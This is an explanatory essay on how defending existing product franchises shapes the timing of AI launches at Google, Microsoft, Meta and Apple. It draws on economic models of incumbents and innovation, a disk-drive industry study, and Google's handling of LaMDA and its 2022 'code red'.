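# How Protecting Existing Products Drives the AI Race at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple

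## What is a product franchise, and how can an AI model threaten one?

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple are among the largest companies in the world, and all four grew rich before anyone made money from a chatbot. Google did it with web search, Microsoft with office software and the Windows operating system, Meta with the social networks Facebook and Instagram, and Apple with the iPhone. In November 2022 OpenAI, then a company of a few hundred people, released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then the four older firms have put broadly similar AI models into their own products. These models answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks on a computer.

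The reasons these firms hurry or wait matter in practice to anyone who worries about the dangers of such models. Better safety research can change a launch date if the firm launches when its researchers think the model is ready, but may change it very little if the firm launches because a rival is about to take its customers.

A product franchise is an established product line whose users, habits and contracts bring in large, repeated profits. Investors already use the word in this sense. When Google's parent company, Alphabet, published disappointing quarterly results in October 2026, the fund manager David Wagner described a market "worried about AI cannibalizing the franchise" (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). A franchise is valuable because its profits repeat. Most people who searched with Google last year will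 do so again this year without weighing the alternatives, so Google does not have to win them over again.

That hold can be weaker than it looks. Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, the annual report that US-listed companies file for investors, acknowledges that rival products are "literally one click away" for users, and that many of Google's advertisers and distributors can end their contracts at any time.

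An incumbent is the firm that already holds the profitable position in a market. Google is the incumbent in search, with 90% of the market according to *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (Stan, 2026). A firm can be the incumbent in one market but not in another. Microsoft is the incumbent in office software but a small challenger in search, where its advertising revenue is about a fifteenth of Google's.

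All four companies are also integrated firms to different degrees, meaning they develop or control AI models and own the products, and often the cloud and chips, through which those models reach users. Alphabet, the most integrated of the four, designs its own AI chips, trains its own Gemini models, and by early 2026 had put Gemini into all fifteen of its products that have at least half a billion users each. A start-up with an equally good model would first have to attract those users.

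A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so a model loses that status as stronger ones appear. Racing means moving faster than a firm would choose if no rival were about to move, and accepting extra risk to do so. A firm that launches quickly because its tests found no problems isn't racing. Outsiders can't directly observe whether a firm is racing, because that depends on what it would have done if no rival were about to move.

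### What each firm has to protect

The table shows each franchise and its weight in the firm's latest full fiscal year. The figures come from the companies' published accounts, except for the iPhone figure, which comes from *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026). Apple (2026) announced a yearly total of $479 billion but did not split it by product.

| Firm and fiscal year | Franchise | How it earns money | Revenue | Share of firm's total |
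|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet), to December 2025 | Google Search | Advertisers pay to appear with search results | $224.5bn of $402.8bn | 56% |
| Microsoft, to June 2026 | Office, sold mainly as Microsoft 365 | Companies and households subscribe, mostly per user | $111.2bn of $331.8bn | 34% |
| Microsoft, to June 2026 | Windows, with Microsoft's own devices | PC makers pay for licences; buyers pay for devices | $17.1bn of $331.8bn | 5% |
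| Meta, to December 2025 | Facebook, Instagram and its other apps | Advertisers pay to appear in users' feeds | Nearly all of about $200bn | About 98% |
| Apple, to September 2026 | iPhone | Customers buy handsets | $254.1bn of $478.8bn | 53% |

Shares of revenue understate the importance of some of these products. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the division that contains Office earned $83.9 billion of operating income on $140.0 billion of revenue, a margin of 60%. The margin was 41% for the cloud division and 27% for the division with Windows, Xbox and search. The Office division thus brought in 42% of Microsoft's revenue but 54% of its operating income. These margins depend partly on how Microsoft spreads shared costs, including the cost of training AI, across its divisions. The revenue figure for Office also covers more than Office, because the line for business customers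 includes security software and the version of Windows that companies use.

Apple also earns money from iPhone owners after they buy the phone. Apple (2026) reported $91.7 billion of revenue from services, including the App Store, payments and online storage, for the nine months to June 2026. It kept 76% of that revenue after direct costs, compared with 40% of its revenue from devices. Many people buy these services because they own an iPhone, so when a customer gives up the phone, Apple can lose profit from services as well as from handset sales.

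Microsoft also differs from the other companies in having both an old business to protect and a fast-growing one to expand. Its largest line is now servers and cloud computing, at $129.4 billion, up 31% in a year. A good part of the demand comes from customers who want to run AI. A hurried launch could therefore serve either the old business or the growing one.

### How a model can take the business away

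The most obvious danger is that users switch to another company's AI product for the same task. Suppose someone wants a dishwasher that fits under a low counter. A few years ago, they would have searched Google, which would have shown ads alongside the results and charged a shop when they clicked on its ad. If they ask ChatGPT instead, Google loses both the search and the ad revenue. Alphabet warns its investors that consumers "may change how they obtain information online".

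The damage to Google depends heavily on which questions people take to an AI model instead. Advertisers value a question about which dishwasher to buy far more than one about the date of the Battle of Hastings. Google could therefore lose a great many factual questions with little effect on its revenue, while losing even a modest number of shopping questions could do it serious financial harm.

Google's search revenue has kept growing so far, even though ChatGPT had a billion users by June 2026, according to Stan. Revenue rose from $175.0 billion in 2023 to $224.5 billion in 2025. It was up 19% year on year in the first quarter of 2026 and, Huamani reported, 12% in the third. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the number of searches was growing at its fastest yearly rate in five years.

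Alphabet's shares nonetheless fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading that day. Slowing search growth was one of the worries, but the company had also recorded an $8.7 billion loss on investments and missed forecasts for total revenue, so the fall is a poor measure of the threat from chatbots. A threatened franchise is better defined as one whose future profits have become doubtful. Managers can act on that doubt years before any loss appears. Google has done so by putting AI-generated answers into Search, though the effects on revenue are hard to isolate.

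A second danger is that a rival's AI agent can come between the firm and its customer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by operating other software. In October 2024 Anthropic, an AI company with no older business, released a model that could move a cursor, click and type on an ordinary computer. Suppose a finance manager asks such an agent to update the quarterly budget. The agent opens the workbook in Excel, corrects the formulas and drafts the covering email. Microsoft still collects its subscription fee, but the manager no longer looks at Excel and has less and less reason to care whether the agent uses Excel or a cheaper spreadsheet.

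The way Microsoft charges adds to the exposure. By Microsoft's own account, revenue from business customers depends mainly on how many people have subscriptions and how much each one brings in. If one agent does work that used to occupy five clerks, the employer may start asking why it pays for five subscriptions. (It may also end up paying Microsoft for the agent, which is presumably what Microsoft hopes.)

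Similarly, an assistant from another company that books taxis, orders dinner and answers messages would make it easier for people to switch phones. But Apple writes the iPhone's operating system and can decide what an outside assistant may do on it, a defence that Google lacks against ChatGPT. The threat to a phone franchise therefore depends as much on who controls access as on whose model is more capable.

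The remaining danger is that a paid feature becomes cheap to copy, which limits what its owner can charge. Microsoft sells Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that summarizes meetings and drafts documents inside Office. A small software company can rent a capable model from one of several suppliers, paying by the amount of text it processes, and offer much the same summary for less. Microsoft now lists "AI-first application companies" among the competitors to Office. It also tells investors that growth in Office depends partly on adding AI features. If those features are easy to imitate, Microsoft may be unable to raise what it charges for Office, even if it keeps every customer.

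An incumbent can also copy a start-up's best feature and add it to a subscription that millions of companies already pay for. When features are cheap to copy, a young firm with one product probably suffers more than Microsoft does, at least while customers prefer to buy everything in one place.

### What "pace" can mean

These dangers call for different responses, and not all of them require a stronger model. For example, a firm that fears imitation might cut its price, while one that fears an outside agent might build its own agent on a rented model. So the claim that competition "speeds up AI" is too vague to test unless we specify what is speeding up.

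The speed of the AI race can mean three things. The first is how fast a firm trains new and more capable models. This depends on researchers, chips and data centres, and firms commit to much of it years ahead. The second is how soon a firm lets outsiders use a model it has already trained. An executive can change that release date in an afternoon. The third is how fast a firm builds models into the products it already sells, which depends on product managers, the cost of each answer and how much change users will accept. Alphabet is organized along similar lines, running some of its frontier research centrally and accounting for it separately from the Google divisions that sell advertising and cloud services.

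A threat may affect one of these without affecting the others. ChatGPT's success led Google to declare a "code red" in December 2022, an internal emergency that moved staff onto the problem. Google could release a chatbot sooner because it had already trained the kind of model it needed. Apple could put a chatbot into the iPhone by paying another company for a model instead of training a frontier model itself. A firm could also train models faster than ever without releasing its strongest ones.

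Spending is an especially unreliable sign of whether a company is defending an existing product. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in October 2026 that capital expenditure would "increase significantly" in 2027. The new data centres could help defend Search, but Google's cloud customers need them too, and cloud revenue had just risen 103% in a year, to $30.7 billion for the quarter. The total doesn't show how much of the new capacity will train models, how much will run them in Google's own products, and how much Google will rent out.

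The distinction matters for safety because each step brings different risks. Training creates a new capability, which may be dangerous even inside the firm. Release makes it available to people who might misuse it. Building it into Search or Office brings it to a very large number of people who did not seek it out.

### Two explanations for the timing of launches

One explanation for when these firms launch is franchise defence, meaning that they time launches in response to threats to the products that earn their money. The other is research judgment, meaning that the timing depends on whether a firm's researchers and safety staff think a model is ready to be trained further, released or built into a product. Alphabet describes its central research as developing "the frontier models that serve our businesses", which supports the first explanation only slightly. Companies write these reports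 for shareholders, and would describe research as good for business whatever the engineers' motives.

If a firm times its AI launches to protect its franchise, it can be expected to hold back a working model while no rival threatens that franchise, because a launch would mainly disrupt profits it already earns. Once a rival's product starts to attract its customers, the firm should launch within weeks or months, starting with the most exposed product. It should also be willing to launch with known faults that it had earlier treated as reasons to wait.

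If a firm instead times its launches by research judgment, a launch should follow a change in the model or in what the firm knows about it, such as a lower rate of false answers or a completed safety test. A bad test result should delay the launch even when a rival is ahead. The firm should also hold its products to about the same standard whether or not rivals threaten them.

Launch dates alone will seldom show whether competition or research judgment led a firm to release a model. Research methods spread quickly between companies, so several firms may become ready at about the same time and look as if they were chasing each other. A rival's launch is also evidence that a careful researcher should consider. If millions of people use a chatbot that sometimes invents facts, and mostly cope, it's reasonable to worry less about releasing another one. It would help more to know what changed inside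 the firm between deciding to wait and deciding to launch. If the model and its test results were the same and only the competition had changed, research judgment is a weak explanation for the launch. Emails and memos from the time are better evidence of this than later interviews, because few executives like to say that they launched in a panic.

One weakness of franchise defence as an explanation is that it can account for both delay and haste. Unless its supporters say in advance which to expect, no launch date could count against it. In the version above, a firm waits until a rival arrives and then hurries. Evidence against that version would include a firm that rushed out a risky model with no competitor in sight, or one that stood still while a rival took its customers.

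Both explanations could be partly right. Researchers might set a minimum standard, and executives might choose the release date once a model passes it. If so, the question is whether the standard drops when a rival appears. A firm could also be rushing to earn new revenue rather than to protect existing revenue. Microsoft and Google, for example, both have cloud businesses growing much faster than their old franchises.

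## Does economic theory expect an incumbent to race or to wait?

In economic theory, an incumbent waits while it feels safe and hurries once it thinks a rival is about to launch. In 1962, Kenneth Arrow explained why an incumbent would wait. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why it would move first. Much of the later work is about which reason is stronger under which conditions.

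One set of invented numbers can illustrate both arguments. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from an old product and could launch a new one that does much of the same job, and a single rival might launch something similar. The profits below leave out the cost of launching.

| What happens | Incumbent earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches | 100 | 0 |
| Incumbent launches first | 110 | 0 |
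| Rival launches alone | 30 | 60 |

### Why a secure incumbent waits

Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, considered an invention that lowers the cost of producing a product. A monopolist whose profit rises from P to P′ gains only P′ − P. An outside inventor who licenses the invention to a competitive industry has no old profit to lose. If the invention is so good that the old method can no longer compete, the outsider gains the full P′. If P is 100 and P′ is 110, the monopolist gains 10 and the outsider gains 110. Arrow concluded that monopoly power "acts as a strong disincentive to further innovation".

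Arrow showed that the outsider also gains more from a smaller invention, one that leaves the old method in use. This is because the saving applies to each unit sold, and a monopolist sells fewer units because it keeps its price high. In the table, the rival earns only 60 because the old product still competes with the new one, but the incumbent gains only 10. If launching cost either of them 40, the rival would launch and a secure incumbent would not.

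An incumbent has a weaker incentive to launch a new product because the product would partly replace profits the company already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, credits the name to the economist Jean Tirole.

Arrow's result depends on a strong assumption, which he stated explicitly, that only the monopolist can invent anything. He wrote that a firm whose lead is temporary, and which can't keep out newcomers with inventions of their own, should count as closer to competition than to monopoly. Google's position in search, where it says rivals are one click away, is closer to that description than to Arrow's monopoly.

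Arrow's result also concerns cheaper production, whereas a chatbot is a new product. A monopolist can sometimes sell the old and new products side by side to different customers and earn more than a newcomer could with the new one alone. According to *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023), this can give the monopolist a stronger incentive than the newcomer when the new product suits different tastes, but not when it is simply better than the old one. A chatbot arguably fits both cases to some degree, since some people prefer a conversation to a page of links, and for some questions nearly everyone would.

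### Why a threatened incumbent moves first

Gilbert and Newbery's 1982 model adds a rival. An incumbent and a newcomer compete for the patent on a new technology, and whichever spends more gets it, as in an auction.

With the numbers in the table, the incumbent earns 110 if it wins the patent and 30 if it loses, so it would pay up to 80. The rival earns 60 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it would pay up to 60. The incumbent outbids it. More generally, the incumbent wins whenever

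monopoly profit − incumbent's profit alongside a rival > rival's profit,

which is the same as saying that one firm's monopoly profit exceeds the two rivals' combined profit. Here 110 is greater than 30 + 60. The condition often holds, because two competing sellers push down each other's prices and a single seller doesn't have to. The incumbent is thus defending a larger sum than the newcomer can hope to win. This is the preemption motive, an incumbent's stronger incentive to launch first because a rival's launch would destroy profits it already earns.

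Gilbert acknowledges that the result holds only if three conditions are met together. The higher spender must be nearly certain to win, the patent must leave everyone else no way into the market, and the incumbent must start as a monopolist. If there are many incumbents and the improvement is small, a newcomer may be willing to bid more than any of them.

The two firms must also be unable to make a deal. Salant (1982) pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that if the winner can sell the patent, a newcomer that is better at research will win the race and the incumbent has no need to preempt it. In the example, the rival would sell for anything over 60 and the incumbent would pay up to 80, so a price between the two suits both. Gans and Stern (*Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, 2000) likewise treat a licence or a takeover as the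 natural outcome when a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined. An incumbent with money can therefore respond to a threat without speeding up its own research, although competition authorities may object to the purchase.

### When waiting stops paying

Most incumbents are neither perfectly safe nor certain to face a rival. Let p be the chance that the rival launches while the incumbent waits. If the incumbent launches, it earns 110. If it waits, it earns 100 with probability 1 − p and 30 with probability p, which averages 100 − 70p. The gain from launching is therefore

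110 − (100 − 70p) = 10 + 70p.

Gilbert and Newbery disagree with Arrow largely about the value of p. When p is zero, the gain is 10, the same as for Arrow's monopolist. When p is one, the gain is 80, the most that the incumbent would bid for the patent in Gilbert and Newbery's auction.

Now suppose that launching early costs 40, because the product still makes embarrassing mistakes, each answer is expensive to produce, and the engineers have to drop other work. The incumbent should launch only if 10 + 70p is greater than 40, which means waiting until p passes about 0.43.

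Suppose p stays at 0.1 for several years. The gain from launching is 17, well below the cost, so the incumbent doesn't launch. Then a start-up shows a convincing demonstration and p jumps to 0.6. The gain rises to 52, and the incumbent launches the product it had sensibly held back a month earlier, with the same faults. A firm can therefore shelve a product for years and then rush it out without any new research result, which is racing in the strict sense.

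Rivals don't have to be especially strong to make the incumbent race, provided there are enough of them. The incumbent would wait if it faced a single start-up with a 12% chance of launching, but if it faces five, each with an independent 12% chance, the chance that at least one launches is about 47%.

Research can still affect this decision by changing the cost of launching early. If better testing and fewer false answers cut that cost from 40 to 20, the threshold for p falls from 0.43 to 0.14, and the firm may launch even though the competition hasn't changed. But the launch cost includes only the firm's own expected losses, so harm to other people counts only to the extent that it affects the firm through lawsuits, lost customers or its managers' consciences.

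Suppose the new product would earn 85 instead of 110, perhaps because a written answer leaves less room for ads. If no rival appears, launching now lowers the incumbent's revenue from 100 to 85. The gain from launching, before costs, is 85 − (100 − 70p), or 70p − 15, and with the same cost of 40 the threshold rises to about 0.79. If the incumbent is sure that the rival is coming, it can launch and keep 45 after costs, or wait and keep 30. A firm may therefore rationally launch a product that lowers its revenue, and a fall in revenue afterwards wouldn't prove that the launch was a mistake.

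The 85 case also fails Gilbert and Newbery's condition, since 85 is less than 30 + 60. In an auction, the incumbent would bid at most 55, and the rival would beat it with 60. But here the incumbent only has to cover its own launch cost of 40, not outbid the rival, so it may still launch first.

The incumbent might also be unable to keep the rival out. The original product earns 110 if the incumbent has the market to itself. If the rival's decision to launch doesn't depend on what the incumbent does, and the rival launches, an early launch by the incumbent saves only half of the 70 at risk, and the extra 10 disappears. At p = 1, the incumbent would earn 65 after launching and 30 after waiting. The gain of 35 is less than the cost of 40, so the incumbent does not launch, even though it is certain to lose most of its profit. From outside, this would look like complacency. The result is close,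 though, since the gain would be 45 and the incumbent would launch if the extra 10 survived the rival's arrival.

A threat to its existing business will thus make a firm hurry only if the firm believes that launching will protect much of what it stands to lose.

### Uncertain research and closely matched rivals

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the firm that spends more is sure to win, but research seldom works like that. Reinganum's *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (1983) instead assumes that spending only improves a firm's chances. The probability that a firm makes the discovery by time t is 1 − e^(−ht), where h is a success rate that rises with spending. If h is 0.5 a year, the firm has a 39% chance of success in the first year and, if it fails, the same chance in the next.

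This can reverse the preemption result. When the rival is unlikely to succeed soon, an incumbent that speeds up its research mostly ends its existing profits sooner. When the rival is likely to succeed and the new technology will completely replace the old one, both firms are competing for the same prize, so the incumbent has no extra reason to spend. Overall, the incumbent spends less than the newcomer and will more often lose its position. Reinganum later found the same pattern with many challengers and a series of inventions, each of which made the previous one worthless.

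But the reversal is certain only if the new product destroys the old one. Gilbert notes that when the old technology remains a close substitute, it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate. Google's search revenue is still growing, so for now the company is closer to the conditions that favour preemption.

Reinganum's formula also leaves out experience. A laboratory that has worked on a problem for five years is as likely to succeed next month as one that started yesterday and spends the same amount. That is hard to believe of AI, where firms build up chips, data and skilled staff. Economists have also modelled races in which experience counts, but their results differ. In some of these models, a firm with a clear lead can guarantee success, and the others give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983)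 examines why it matters whether a firm that is behind can jump ahead, since a firm that can't has little reason to keep going. In other models, the leader relaxes because its past work already gives it a good chance, and the follower works harder to catch up.

The models so far have one incumbent defending its position against newcomers, but Google, Microsoft and Meta also compete with one another. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studies how firms respond when competition across an industry becomes tougher. In its model, each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart.

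Suppose a firm that is one step ahead earns 100 and the one behind earns nothing. If the two are level and avoid undercutting each other, each earns 40, so pulling ahead is worth an extra 60. If competition becomes fiercer and level firms earn only 10, pulling ahead is worth an extra 90, so they do more research. A firm that is behind does less research, because drawing level is now worth only 10 instead of 40.

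Which effect matters more depends on how many industries have evenly matched firms, and in the model, innovation can first rise with competition and then fall. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted U in data on 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked at an average margin of about 5%, after subtracting the cost of capital. Because innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, they also used shifts in competition that came from privatization, the European single market and British competition inquiries, and found a similar curve.

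For AI, this suggests that firms with models of similar quality should push hardest to get ahead and that a firm far behind may try less hard. I would not put much weight on where the peak lies. The finding is about average British industries, so it is a stretch to apply it to Microsoft's Office division, whose 60% margin would place it far towards the low-competition end, where more competition goes with more innovation. Patents also measure inventions, and a firm can invent a great deal without releasing any of it. The model also assumes that whenever the leading firm takes a new step, its rival automatically copies the previous one, so the leader does no research.

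### Why a firm might respond late anyway

These economic theories assume that a firm acts as a single rational decision-maker. Researchers who study organizations have argued that large firms often respond late even when a quick response would be profitable.

Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the makers of hard disk drives because new generations of drives followed one another quickly. New drives were physically smaller and at first held less data. The established makers' best customers built larger computers and wanted more storage, so they had no use for the smaller drives. Engineers at some established firms had already built working versions, but their managers asked existing customers, heard little interest, and put the money into improving the old line. By the time the small drives were good enough for those customers too, newer firms were ahead. In Christensen's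 account, the managers made this mistake by following what is usually good management practice.

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark put more weight on how a firm divides its work. They argued in 1990 that a company's teams and habits of communication come to mirror the product it makes. The company then copes well with a better component but badly with a change in how the components fit together, because nobody has the job of noticing it. In 1993 Henderson found that among makers of the machines that print circuit patterns onto chips, established firms got less out of their research than newcomers did when the technology changed radically, so a reluctance to invest doesn't fully explain their trouble. A search company with separate teams for ranking links and selling ads could have a similar difficulty with a product that writes one answer, however good its AI researchers are.

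In terms of the worked example, Christensen's managers underestimate p because they listen to customers who are happy with the old product. Henderson's firms face a higher cost of launching than they expected. Either problem would make a firm late by its own standards. The difference from calculated waiting shows once the threat is obvious. A firm that was waiting for good reason should then be able to move quickly, while one with the wrong habits will struggle for years.

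### What happened among makers of hard disks

The best attempt to measure these motives against each other is also a study of the disk drive industry. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) examines why established makers were slower than newcomers to adopt a new generation of drives. Cannibalization, the sales a firm's old product loses to its own new one, explained at least 57% of the gap.

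The data come from an annual trade publication that recorded the world's drive makers in detail. Across the five generations of drives described in Igami's 2013 draft, only about half of the established firms ever moved to the next generation, and those that did were roughly two years behind the newcomers. The main analysis covers the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes were used in desktop computers and so competed directly.

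Igami first estimated how readily buyers would switch between old and new drives, which shows how much a firm's new drive would reduce sales of its old one. He then worked out what the drives cost to make and how much profit each firm could expect with any number of competitors. Finally, he built a model in which firms look ahead and decide each year whether to stay as they are, adopt the new drive or leave the industry. He used the model to find the adoption costs that best explain what the firms did.

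He used the model to remove one motive at a time. To remove cannibalization, he split each established firm into two imaginary companies, one selling old drives and the other free to launch new ones without considering the effect on the first. The gap is the difference between the share of newcomers and the share of established firms that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the early years.

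| Version of the model in the 2013 draft | Gap in adoption (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 |
| Without cannibalization | 5.3 |
| Without preemption | 16.5 |
| Without established firms' cost advantage | 51.7 |

The draft attributed about half of the gap to cannibalization, a little less than the published paper did. Both motives from the theory show up clearly. Fear of hurting their old sales held the established firms back, while fear of rivals pushed them forward. Without the fear of rivals, the gap would have been 59% wider.

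The timing also resembles the worked example. In the model, the yearly chance that an established firm would adopt the new drive rose to 37% around 1988, just before demand grew sharply, and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and entering as the thirteenth was no longer worth the cost, so most of the firms that had not yet adopted the drive gave up.

Igami's results don't fit well with the idea that established firms were slow to adopt the new drive because adopting it cost them more. He estimated that it cost them less than half as much as it cost newcomers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, most of which they could recover by leaving. Igami also could not calculate margins of error for these costs, and he acknowledges that newcomers may have been better at the innovation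 itself.

The 57% also may not apply to Google or Microsoft, because disk makers had very thin profit margins and dozens of competitors. A firm with a large and profitable franchise loses more when its own new product replaces the old one, but it also loses more when a rival's product does. The motives to wait and to race both get stronger, and the disk drive data don't show which would grow faster.

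### Where AI products break the assumptions

The biggest difference is that no firm can patent the idea of a chatbot and keep everyone else out. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the winner of the patent is safe even if it never sells the new product. An AI company that keeps a breakthrough secret has no such protection, so it has to launch to keep its users. Rivals can still launch too, so the version of the example in which launching saves only half of the money at risk is probably closer to the truth than the one in which the rival gets nothing.

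Instead of launching fully or waiting, AI firms can also offer a model to a few thousand testers, to one country or only to paying customers, and withdraw it if it goes wrong. A limited release costs less than a full one, so it makes sense at a lower p. It also shows the firm how people use the product, which is a reason to release early even without rivals. However, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini describe a market in which one firm launches a poor product early and another makes more money by launching a better one later. Whether that happens in AI depends on how easily users switch. If they form habits with the first chatbot they try, launching a better one later may not help much.

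The invention in Arrow's model made each unit cheaper to produce, but a generated answer can cost more than a page of links each time someone asks. A successful launch could therefore reduce an incumbent's profit through both lost ad revenue and higher running costs, which makes the 85 version of the example more realistic than the 110 version.

An incumbent may also profit from its rival's success. Many AI companies rent computing from the large cloud providers, and some of those providers own shares in them. Suppose the incumbent in the example collects a quarter of the rival's 60. A rival launch then leaves it with 45 instead of 30, and the threshold for launching, with the original product and the cost of 40, rises from 0.43 to about 0.55. The models I have described assume the incumbent gets none of the newcomer's gain. An incumbent with such income should be somewhat more willing to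 wait than one that only has an existing product to defend.

Finally, most of these models treat discovering something and selling it as one step, whereas AI firms can train a system and keep it to themselves. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a delay between the two steps in a model of two AI firms, where moving faster also increases a danger they share. It finds that hidden progress makes it harder for the firms to agree to go slowly, because one can build up a lead before the other notices. Hidden progress also makes p partly a guess about what is going on inside other companies.

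Having an unreleased model ready also reduces the loss from waiting. If the incumbent can answer a rival's launch quickly enough to lose only 35 instead of 70, the gain from going first falls to 10 + 35p. The threshold for p rises to about 0.86, so the firm can reasonably hold back its model until a rival's launch is very likely.

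## Why did Google hold back its chatbot and then launch one within months?

Google described a working chatbot in a research paper in 2020, kept it from the general public for three years, and then launched a version of it less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's managers seem to have held the chatbot back mainly because they feared its mistakes would harm users and Google's reputation. But they launched it because ChatGPT threatened Search, over the objections of staff responsible for assessing the risks.

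### Why LaMDA stayed inside Google

The chatbot began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube. It was a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. De Freitas and his colleagues called it Meena and trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Noam Shazeer later joined them. He had helped develop the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most similar models. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications.

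A March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, reports that De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to let outside researchers try the chatbot. They also wanted to add it to Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used each month, and later asked for a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused, at least once saying that the program fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's product manager until 2020, said leadership gave the same reason for refusing even a limited release.

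In May 2021 Sundar Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual developer conference, but the audience saw only two prerecorded conversations, in which the chatbot answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay at Google but did not promise them a release. They left late that year and founded a chatbot company, Character.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered launching a version of it in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his belief caused a dispute inside Google. This claim rests on his word, and Google fired him that year. By the end of 2022 the public could try LaMDA only through an app called AI Test Kitchen, whose three demonstrations were much narrower than ChatGPT, according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023*.

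Google was cautious partly because the technology made things up, an especially serious fault in a product from a company that people use to check facts. People who had used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, compared such models to a child who thinks they have to give an answer and makes up a plausible one.

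Google's managers also worried about embarrassment. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users coaxed it into supporting Adolf Hitler. Nemade told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that Tay and the fear of bad publicity were the main obstacles to a launch. Google had had scandals of its own, too. In 2015 its photo service labelled pictures of two Black people as "gorillas". In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. (Gebru said Google fired her, which Google denied.)

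Google may also have held back its chatbot because it feared losing clicks on ads in Search, which would be an example of the replacement effect. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a start-up building similar technology, told Grant and Metz of the New York Times that if Google gave people the perfect answer, "you won't click on any ads".

The US Department of Justice took up the idea in its antitrust case against Google, which went to trial in autumn 2023. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that the department argued Google was far ahead in generative AI and withheld it for fear of losing its search monopoly. The department's lawyers pointed to how quickly Google produced AI tools once Microsoft entered the race. That speed shows that Google had usable technology, but not why it had withheld it. The department also had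 to show that Google had harmed consumers, which a deliberate delay would have helped to prove. Alba and Nylen quote no Google document that gives lost clicks as the reason for the delay.

A chatbot could threaten Google's advertising business by performing badly enough to damage people's trust in Search, or by performing well enough to replace it. Better test results would ease the first worry but make the second worse. The Journal's sources inside and around Google described executives as wary of what public demonstrations might do to the company's reputation and its advertising, which sounds much more like the first worry. Fear of losing clicks also can't explain why Google refused to let outside researchers try LaMDA, since a few academics chatting with it would have taken almost no traffic from Search.

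Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Search, testified at the trial that it had been "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because of its false and toxic answers. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, since admitting a commercial motive would have helped the government. What Google's leaders told their own staff ten months earlier is better evidence.

### What Pichai and Dean told staff

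In early December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT appeared, Google held a meeting for all staff. One of the most popular questions from employees was whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for a while. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar capabilities but that a mistake would do it more harm, because people have to be able to trust its answers. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes CNBC's report of the meeting at length. Dean said that Google faced much greater "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He said the technology wasn't yet ready for a broad rollout, and that models make up answers when they are unsure, giving the example of a claim that elephants lay the largest eggs.

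Dean said Google was "absolutely looking" to put language models into real products, and Pichai promised "a lot" for 2023, so neither was arguing that Google should wait indefinitely.

Dean's answer combines a judgment about the technology with one about Google. Any researcher could measure the made-up answers, but the reputational risk depends on who launches the model, so the same model could be ready for a start-up and not for Google. After a week of watching the public enjoy ChatGPT, Dean still said the technology was unready. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported that James Manyika, another senior vice president, was also urging caution in public that month.

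### The code red

Google declared the code red within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December, Grant and Metz attributed the decision to Google's management, and a New York Times report a month later attributed it to Pichai. According to a memo and an audio recording that Grant and Metz obtained, Pichai disrupted the work of many groups to respond to the threat. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build and release AI products until its developer conference in May. One executive called the effort make or break for Google's future.

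Pichai also invited back Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since giving up their daily roles in 2019. In several meetings that December, they reviewed the AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into Search.

A slide presentation set out more than 20 new products for 2023, along with a demonstration of a chatbot version of Search. Many had little to do with answering questions, such as an image generator, a tool for trying on clothes, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, an app that displayed shoes in three dimensions, and several aids for programmers. This range suggests that the plan was meant to do more than defend Search. Some of the products could earn new revenue for Google's cloud division, and others look like projects already under way that suddenly gained support.

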